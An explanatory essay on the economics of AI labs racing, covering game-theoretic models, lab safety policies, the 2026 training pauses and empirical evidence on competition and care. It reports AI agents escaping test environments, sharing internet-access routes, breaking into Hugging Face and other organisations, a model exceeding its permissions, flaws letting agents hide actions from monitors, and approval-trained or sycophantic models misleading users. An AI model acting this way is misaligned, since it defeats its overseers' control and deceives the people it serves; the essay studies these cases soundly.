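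Most of the racing hurdle comes from the prize, but the prize's share of the danger depends on which cause is removed first. If the prize stopped depending on speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab were first made to count all the hazard its own research adds, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would close only 39% of the original gap. The two causes multiply each other, so there is no single right way to divide the blame. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the main case and 44% in the lower-risk one.

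Labs also respond to safer technology by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

### Scenario inputs, not estimates

None of Gan's percentages is an estimate of the real risk from AI. The 75% figure and the 18 months are the AI Futures Project's judgments, which Gan calls illustrative. Gan also assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, then works out how strong the competition must be to make them choose that. The model therefore shows what would have to be true if labs raced, but it isn't evidence that they do.

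The fit also fails under some plausible assumptions. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, a contest can't explain why labs would stop at 50%, because they would go faster even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. The survey questions are broader than Gan's, but someone who accepts such numbers should conclude that the prize matters less than Gan's main case suggests, and that it matters less whether the labs race. At a 5% risk, a month's delay at that speed is worth 0.31%, which is only just above the hurdle for the common rule.

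The common rule maximises the value of the labs and ignores everyone else, so an impartial planner wouldn't choose it either. The planner would also count the lives of outsiders, which is a reason to go more slowly, and the benefits to customers, which is a reason to go faster.

The paper is also very new, so other economists have had little time to look for mistakes. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says that a human checked all of it.

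### If every lab published its findings

Gan finds that labs would slow down by themselves if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, the same share as under the common rule.

Publication removes both reasons for racing. No lab can get ahead, because its rivals learn of every discovery as soon as it does. Each discovery also moves every lab forward equally, so a lab that does more research brings everyone's success closer and raises everyone's hazard in the same proportion. It therefore compares the full value of a month with *r*, as the industry would under a common rule.

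This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, because they considered teams that learn how capable their rivals are, while Gan's labs acquire their rivals' capabilities. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to speed up, but labs that acquire each other's capabilities can't win by moving faster.

The result describes an ideal that real publication wouldn't reach. Gan notes that any delay in publishing gives the lab a head start, that labs could keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. A lab also has no reason to publish first and lose its advantage, so somebody would have to enforce the rule. The model also keeps the number of labs fixed, but free access to the best methods would let new developers join the race, and some might be careless or malicious.

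Labs today are far from this ideal because they keep so much secret. Partial openness could be worse than either full openness or full secrecy if it helped new competitors catch up while leaving each lab some secrets to use as an advantage in the race.

### Does AI have a finish line?

All three models depend on a reward for being first. The Harvard economist Jason Furman doubts that there is a lasting one. In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), he says that AI has no finish line and that companies will keep racing. He compares AI models to cars whose top speed rises from 300 to 500 miles an hour, a difference that racing drivers would care about, while most people would be happy with a car that does 100.

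Furman also argues that AI lacks the feature that made earlier technology companies so dominant. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but you can use Claude even if your friends use ChatGPT, and switching between them is fairly easy. In a later conversation, which Krugman (2026) published as *Bubbel Trubbel*, Furman said that a customer who complains to Claude about high bills will get advice on switching to ChatGPT. He also thinks it is almost impossible to stop AI knowledge from spreading, so rivals will copy much of what a leader discovers. That would fit Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep little of the value of their innovations.

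But Furman makes important exceptions. In cybersecurity, espionage and war, the second-best system may not work at all, because its usefulness depends on how it compares with an opponent's. Which company leads at the frontier also affects companies' market value, and so who becomes a millionaire or billionaire. An executive might race for that reason even if the winner's identity made little difference to the rest of the economy.

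The US government's AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race and says the United States must win. Lawfare criticises this comparison for implying a finish line that AI doesn't have, but accepts that American leadership can bring some benefits.

The best argument for a large prize is that AI may speed up AI research. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that a country a few months behind in AGI could be behind permanently. Gan's scenario illustrates how this could happen. Research becomes ten times as fast over the period, so the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three. When the leader finishes, a rival three months behind would be only halfway there.

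Furman and Aschenbrenner are partly describing different periods. Furman is mostly talking about AI as people use it now, and Aschenbrenner about a time when AI does most of the research. Easy switching between chatbots today is weak evidence of what a company with a large lead could do then. But Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the leader keeping its discoveries secret, and Furman's point about copying is a good reason to doubt that it could.

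### How long models stay in front

Recent leads in AI have been short, whereas long ones would suggest a valuable prize. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of how capable models are. According to *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

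These figures support Furman, but less strongly than they seem to, because many of the new leading models came from the company that was already ahead. Going by Epoch AI's dates and scores, OpenAI's models led from August 2025 to mid-June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro did.

Even so, the company's lead was small. In June, OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's scored 161.0, and each score could easily be off by several points. Frontier scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so that gap equals about a week of progress. The best Chinese model on the list scored 153.2 in May 2026, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed six months earlier.

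Another limitation of the index is that it mostly covers released models, while a lab may have a much better one that only its staff can use. If AI begins to speed up research, the unreleased models would matter most.

### How big the prize has to be

The race in Gan's model doesn't depend on the winner taking everything. With *κ* at 0.075, a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. If a head start mattered half as much, the labs would use only 8% of their computing power for capability research and the risk would fall to 49%. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value would have almost the same effect. So if Furman is right about the prize, the race should be much slower than in Gan's main case, though the risk would still be higher than under a common rule.

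However, firms act on how large they believe the prize is, and they seem to believe it is very large. Furman says that the labs' valuations and spending are what one would expect from companies trying to win most of the market. He told Krugman that this could make sense even if they will probably fail, because a small chance of taking over everything is enough to justify a company's share price. For example, a 2% chance of owning a business worth $50 trillion is worth $1 trillion. A lab that reasons this way would race even if it thought Furman was 98% likely to be right.

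Short leads can also create pressure to race. If customers can switch easily and a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, a lab that delays a release by six months for testing could fall three or four models behind. Because the race has no finish line, the lab might catch up later, but it would also face the same choice again with its next model.

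## When do competing AI firms restrain themselves?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take this exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals slow down too.

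Economists disagree about whether competing AI firms hold back more as the danger grows. In one recent model, firms slow down out of self-interest when the hazard is high enough, but in another, the size of the catastrophe does not affect what they do.

### When danger slows a race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle, both firms face a hazard *λ* of a disaster that would permanently end their profits; otherwise there is no danger. Each firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at a lower rate *β* with its rival's.

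Suppose both firms are level with safety. They can race at top speed, or pace themselves by moving only as fast as safety does. If the hazard is constant and *r* is the discount rate, each choice is worth this many years of current profit:

- Racing together = 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)
- Pacing together = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

Here are the results for made-up numbers, with *α* at 20% a year, *β* at 10%, *r* at 12% and safety advancing half as fast as the firms can.

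| Yearly hazard when ahead of safety | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What the firms may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 20.0 | 14.3 | Race |
| 7% | 11.1 | 14.3 | Race or pace |
| 15% | 5.9 | 14.3 | Pace |

The first cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 5% here. When both firms race, each firm's profits grow five percentage points a year faster than when both pace, so the extra growth is worth a hazard below 5%. The second cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*, or 10%. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up ten percentage points of annual growth, so it will slow down alone only to avoid a hazard above 10%.

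Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down alone loses only 1.5% of its expected profits, but that is enough to deter it. Pacing can last if each firm paces for as long as the other does and otherwise races forever, because the threat of a permanent race keeps both from speeding up.

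Faster safety research helps in this model because it makes pacing less costly. If safety moved at 80% of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%, so even firms facing a 3% hazard could pace. (In Gan's model, racing labs responded to better safety research by going faster.)

However, even a high hazard won't slow the firms if safety is too far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would cost them too much. Pacing is also harder to sustain because the firms care only about their own profits and give no weight to the harm a disaster would do to other people.

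### Hidden progress and mistrust

A firm can't respond to cheating it hasn't detected, and labs often use a model internally before they release it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* therefore adds a delay before each firm learns what its rival has built. A firm can cheat by racing in secret during the delay, and by the time its rival finds out, the lead is too large to close.

With the numbers above and a 7% hazard, the firms can keep pacing with a delay of up to about six and a half years. At 5.5% the limit is about 18 months, and at 5.1% it is about three months. So secrecy does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Secrecy makes no difference below the first cutoff, where the firms never pace, or above the second, where they always can. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

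*Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper, looks at two firms that can't restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop at some point, because each knows that the other will follow. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until disaster strikes.

Restraint also depends on trust, because each firm in the earlier paper may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, both race to disaster. If it is high, two sensible firms will almost certainly stop, and in between they may either stop or race. Faster detection can sometimes make matters worse in this middle range, because a firm that will learn quickly whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops.

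Both papers model only two firms. In an industry with up to a dozen frontier labs, each would have to watch and trust all the others.

### Why a shared loss may deter nobody

The preemption model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* leads to the opposite conclusion about danger. Two rivals each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The winner gets something worth *V* if the AGI is safe, which has probability *p*, and the loser gets nothing. Deployment costs *I*, and a catastrophe costs each rival *D*, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are:

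- Deploying first = *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy = −(1 − *p*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a firm compares them. Going first is better by *pV* − *I*, however large *D* is. For example, suppose AGI is worth 60, has a 50% chance of being safe and costs 10 to deploy:

| Loss in a catastrophe | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy | Advantage of going first |
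| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −30 | −50 | 20 |
| 200 | −80 | −100 | 20 |

The firm goes first in both cases, although it expects to lose by it. It would break even only if AGI were worth 120 in the first case and 220 in the second. A greater danger therefore leads firms to knowingly deploy at a loss in more situations.

Firms race harder when they trust their own safety work more than their rivals'. Suppose a firm thinks its AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 40%. It then believes that going first lowers the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. That reduction is worth 20 to the firm if the loss would be 100, and 40 if it would be 200, so the firm hurries more as the potential loss grows. Its rival may believe the same about its own work, in which case at least one of them is wrong. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites Amodei, Sam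 Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI as leaders who justify taking part in the race this way.

### What separates the two models

The main difference is what a firm expects to happen if it waits. The preemption calculation assumes that the firm's rival will deploy anyway. If the rival would wait too, the firm in the example could get 0 by waiting instead of −30 by deploying, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Fudenberg and Koh allow for both firms waiting because their firms can watch and respond to each other. The preemption paper leaves out this possibility, arguing that the race has already started.

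Similarly, the paper argues that a more destructive nuclear war is a stronger deterrent, because a country that doesn't strike first survives as long as its enemy doesn't strike either. It also cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that cooperation on AGI can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first.

The preemption model also treats second place as worth almost nothing, whereas both firms keep earning in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Jason Furman doubts that AI has a finish line, which is a reason to favour Fudenberg and Koh's model. But even in their model, firms may race between the two cutoffs if each expects the other to, so the preemption model could describe what labs do even if it overstates the value of winning.

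The models differ on how firms would respond to a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows how dangerous AI can be, so a real one could help tell them apart. A May 2026 draft of the preemption paper predicts that a warning shot will do little to slow the race unless it leads to new rules that change what firms stand to gain or lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a warning shot could be enough to make firms pace if it raised their estimates of the hazard. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

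### Commercial reasons for care

Labs also have business reasons to be careful. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regards selling its models for defence against hackers as a critical source of revenue. A company that sells such protection has an interest in stopping its own agents from hacking people.

OpenAI spends money on safety precautions. When it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September, it monitored for signs of misbehaviour in every use where the model could operate software tools, which OpenAI says took significant computing power. It also let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, which presumably cost it some sales.

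Reputation gives labs a reason to prevent accidents that people will notice and can trace back to them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and some of those organisations are probably customers. Reputation gives labs less reason to reduce a small chance of a much larger disaster, because nobody complains about it until it happens.

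Commercial pressure can also make labs less careful. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that they need steadily better models to justify those valuations. Customers can switch to open models, which are often cheaper. They might leave a lab because of an accident, but they might also leave because its new model was six months late.

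### Can one careful firm raise the others' standards?

Anthropic argues that a safety-minded company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its precautions to avoid looking careless. Some evidence supports this. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

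But governments were also pushing for safety policies. Britain asked leading labs to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish similar frameworks. It is hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserves.

In a clearer example, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman had pledged to match this. However, making a promise is easier for a firm than giving up a lead.

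Anthropic once gave up a possible lead. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says it trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic held back before any harm had occurred, but this didn't stop other firms from competing, and by waiting Anthropic may have lost the chance to become the company people most associate with chatbots.

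The argument for a race to the top also gives Anthropic a reason to stay at the frontier, since a company that falls behind has less influence. Rivals may respond by copying its precautions, but they may also go faster, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped this promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

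When the leading labs are as close as OpenAI and Anthropic were in June, none has a significant lead, so a promise that applies only to a clear leader would bind none of them.

Other labs had already made their safeguards depend on what rivals did. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to announce any such change and ensure it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) said the company's adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

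These clauses could be a sign that competition is already weakening safety promises. But they also resemble the strategy that keeps firms slow in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm threatens to speed up if the other does. That strategy also requires a lab to stay slow while its rivals do and to be able to see whether they are, and the clauses provide for neither.

These promises are also only company policy. Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to drop its promise to pause, and any other lab could do the same when competition makes a promise hard to keep, which is when it would matter most.

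### The pauses of 2026

In mid-July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next three months, three labs paused some of their work or held back a model.

| Date in 2026 | What the lab did | What prompted it | Had harm already occurred? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
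| 7 August | OpenAI slowed work on Astra | Tests of the model's hacking skills | Not from Astra |
| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack and the Astra tests | Yes |
| 31 August (announced) | Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Apparently, break-ins by its own models | Yes |
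| 15 September (disclosed) | Meta delayed a model in its Muse series | Safety and security concerns | Not known |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | An agent got onto the internet | Yes, a security breach |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behaviour in internal tests | Not from this model |

The slowdown on 7 August is the best example of a lab acting before harm. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

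Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's own framework required it to slow Astra's release until it had the right safeguards. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. So OpenAI's written promise seems to have changed what it did.

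The delay was short. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), less than four weeks after the announcement.

### What the August pauses cost

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and gets a reward for succeeding, on only the latest models that OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experiments.

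OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the monitoring system raises a serious alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. No law forced OpenAI to accept these substantial and lasting burdens.

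Investigating the attack cost much less. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, at most 0.04% of the $40 billion OpenAI raised in one funding round in 2025. The pause probably didn't set OpenAI back much either. Two weeks of frontier progress amounts to only about half a point on Epoch AI's index, and other research continued during the pause.

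OpenAI also had a chance to stop earlier. Its agents had found ways to reach the internet and were sharing them on a message board they had improvised. By 4 July their activity had caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems. OpenAI says that its security team treated this as a security incident, blocked the routes it knew about and let the hacking tests resume. The attack on Hugging Face began about a week later, and a two-week pause in early July might have prevented it.

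Anthropic's pause followed a similar pattern. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published a month later, describes the tests the company had stopped and the training it had paused.

Meta's delay is harder to judge. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg mentioned it on 15 September while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. The delay helped his argument that companies can manage the risk themselves, and outsiders can't easily check what Meta found or how long the model would have taken to release anyway.

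### What has resumed since

OpenAI's September pause was broader than the one in August but even shorter. It began after a research model used a configuration error on 20 September to get limited internet access. Reuters reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed, and it now bars internet access during this training.

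Outsiders can't easily tell whether the fixes are good enough. In October, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it relies on in practice, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

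GPT-6.1 Astra may be the more expensive case because it was a finished product. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI gave up a planned October launch before this model had harmed anyone, though only after several incidents with other models. The company could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, while it waited.

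### Which dangers do labs stop for?

These events are evidence against the claim that warning shots never work. OpenAI stopped valuable work after the Hugging Face attack and accepted permanent extra costs, even though no new law had changed what it stood to gain.

But the preemption model can explain much of this. In that model, firms disregard only losses that fall equally on all competitors. The Hugging Face attack damaged OpenAI's reputation and disrupted its research far more than it hurt Anthropic or Google, so OpenAI had a private reason to prevent another one. A lab could respond sensibly to every accident of this kind and still race towards a catastrophe that would ruin every lab.

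The pauses are also little evidence of whether labs will slow down because others do. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in August, but each was dealing with break-ins by its own agents. Neither seems to have made its pause depend on the other's, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do.

None of the pauses with known dates lasted more than a few weeks, which suggests that the labs were fixing particular faults rather than waiting for safety research to catch up. In Bostrom's calculations, the best delay is eight months if the risk of extinction starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. A lab that thought the risk was much lower could reasonably be satisfied with a few weeks, but one that took a 20% risk seriously would have to wait far longer, probably while its rivals released several new models.

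## Has competition lowered safety where it can be measured?

The models of AI races predict that labs under pressure from rivals will be less careful. Nobody can test this by making some frontier labs compete and leaving others alone, so the evidence comes from other settings. Researchers have studied volunteers in a game, biologists racing to publish, and small language models trained to please an audience. Most of their results suggest that racing reduces care or honesty somewhat, but US airlines stayed safe when competition increased.

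### A race for a two-pound prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, paired them up and asked each to run a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 of them.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted nine rounds on average, but players didn't know when it would end. Whoever had gone further won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

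The rules made a little cheating very attractive. Here is what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race, in tokens:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

In the two riskier groups, pairs did much better when both stayed safe than when both raced all the way. But a single unsafe move was enough to beat a safe rival, and it carried at most a 10% risk.

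Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions: that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general taste for gambling would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time, a narrowly statistically significant difference.

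Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned their analyses of competition in advance, so those results are more likely to be flukes. If a player had just played safe and the rival hadn't, the player's odds of choosing unsafe next were nearly twice as high as if both had played safe. When the analysis allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

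The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players chose safe development in a round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development in the next. The difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

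Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have acted more safely without one. Also, only a winner could suffer a setback, and it didn't harm the other player, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the losers of the race too. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to the pressure of a race only when the winner alone bears the risk.

### Rushing to publish

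Scientists also race each other for the credit of publishing first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect.

Hill and Stein looked at 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before. They used facts that a scientist would know in advance, such as how many papers already mentioned a protein, to predict how often other researchers would cite its structure. They call this prediction the project's potential. They then compared projects near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) with projects near the bottom (the 10th):

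| | High-potential projects compared with low-potential ones |
| --- | --- |
| Chance that several teams were racing | About 10%, compared with 6% |
| Time from collecting the data to depositing the structure | About two and a half months shorter, or 11% |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

A drop of 0.7 standard deviations would move an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter. So researchers tended to do the worst work on the proteins that mattered most to other scientists.

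Important proteins may be harder to study, which could explain the lower quality. Large proteins are harder, and when Hill and Stein took size into account, they could explain three times as much of the variation in quality. But the link between potential and low quality shrank by only about 10%. Careless scientists might also prefer famous proteins, so Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead researcher. The drop in quality was about a quarter smaller but still clear, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

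Their best test uses publicly funded groups whose job is to map as many different proteins as possible. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. As the potential importance of a structure rose, quality fell less in these groups' work than in everyone else's. If difficulty explained the poor quality of important structures, the groups' quality should have fallen just as much.

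Hill and Stein also asked researchers in several fields about imaginary projects, randomly varying how competitive each one seemed. Researchers expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks when they thought they had more competition.

This is the strongest evidence here that racing itself makes people less careful. It isn't evidence against markets in particular, because many of these scientists worked at universities and competed for credit rather than profit. The evidence suggests that publishing safety scores might not be enough to stop a race. Anyone could look up the quality of a protein structure, but scientists rushed anyway because the credit went to whoever finished first.

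Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality by producing better structures of the same proteins. This usually required a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Training models to win an audience

Competition could also make AI models less honest, if companies train them to say whatever wins customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

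For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions of a message. Another AI model then played 20 people with different life stories, who each chose between the versions. El and Zou trained the first model to write more like the winning version. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They told the models to stay truthful throughout, and used a third AI model to look for dishonest or harmful content.

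These are the results for the variant with reasons, as a percentage of the messages each model wrote:

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
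| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Some of the lies were the kind a pushy salesperson might tell. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

Most of the rates rose, but the changes were often small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by 40%, from nine to about 13 out of 1,024. Its disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which is harder to dismiss. Llama, however, became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation.

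Dishonesty didn't always bring success either. After training, Qwen's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model only 50.5% of the time. Llama's did better, and real people preferred them in 56% of 925 comparisons.

The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members through life stories, as they did originally, bad behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons (two models, two kinds of training and five kinds of behaviour). When they used age, income and similar facts instead, it increased in 13 of 20. Misleading sales pitches and populism still rose on average, but disinformation in campaigns didn't, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

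The simulated customers also never received the product. A real buyer would notice that the watch case wasn't silicone and might leave a bad review, so a company that cared about its reputation would have a reason to train its model differently. The experiment also tests the effect of training a model for approval, which a company with no competitors could do too if it wanted to sell more.

El and Zou ran into one voluntary safeguard. When they tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, the company's system blocked the attempt. They found no similar barrier to training models for sales or social media.

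### An update that users liked

OpenAI made a similar mistake with a real product when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

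For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training reward. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the company's automatic tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

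The update went against OpenAI's written rules for its models, which discourage sycophancy. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for it to release a model whose goals were so clearly different from the ones OpenAI wanted.

This shows that relying on user approval can make a model less honest, and that a company may rely on it even when its own experts have doubts. It doesn't show that competition was the cause, because OpenAI's account doesn't mention rivals. But competition gives a company more reason to care about what users like in the short term, since they can easily switch to a rival.

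OpenAI also corrected itself quickly. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release, and promised to treat similar problems as a reason to block future launches. It could act this quickly because the fault was easy to notice and the old model was still available.

### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then opened the industry to competition. Many people worried that airlines would spend less on maintenance and training once they had to compete for passengers. *Fear of Flying* (Rose 1992) explains that they suspected American jets had been so safe partly because of the Board's economic controls.

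The predicted wave of crashes did not follow airline deregulation. In *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (1987), the economist Nancy Rose compared accident rates after deregulation with the earlier trend, which matters because flying was already getting safer. She found no decline in safety and weak evidence that it had improved faster than the trend. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, another study of deaths per passenger mile between 1964 and 1986 found no harmful effect, though the researchers tried hard to find one.

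Safety kept improving in later decades. US airlines had 46 fatal accidents in the 1970s and 30 in the 1990s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety Soars to New Heights*, even though Americans flew far more in the 1990s. The Heritage Foundation campaigns for less regulation, but these are simple counts.

This is good evidence that more competition doesn't have to make an industry more dangerous. But Congress had deregulated prices and routes, not safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still approved aircraft designs, licensed pilots and inspected maintenance, and it could stop an unsafe airline from flying. Airlines competed hard on fares, but they all had to meet a minimum level of safety.

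Airlines also had their own reasons to be careful. A crash destroys an expensive aircraft, kills the airline's customers and staff, and frightens away other passengers. We can't tell from the accident figures how much of the good record came from these incentives and how much from the FAA, because both were present the whole time.

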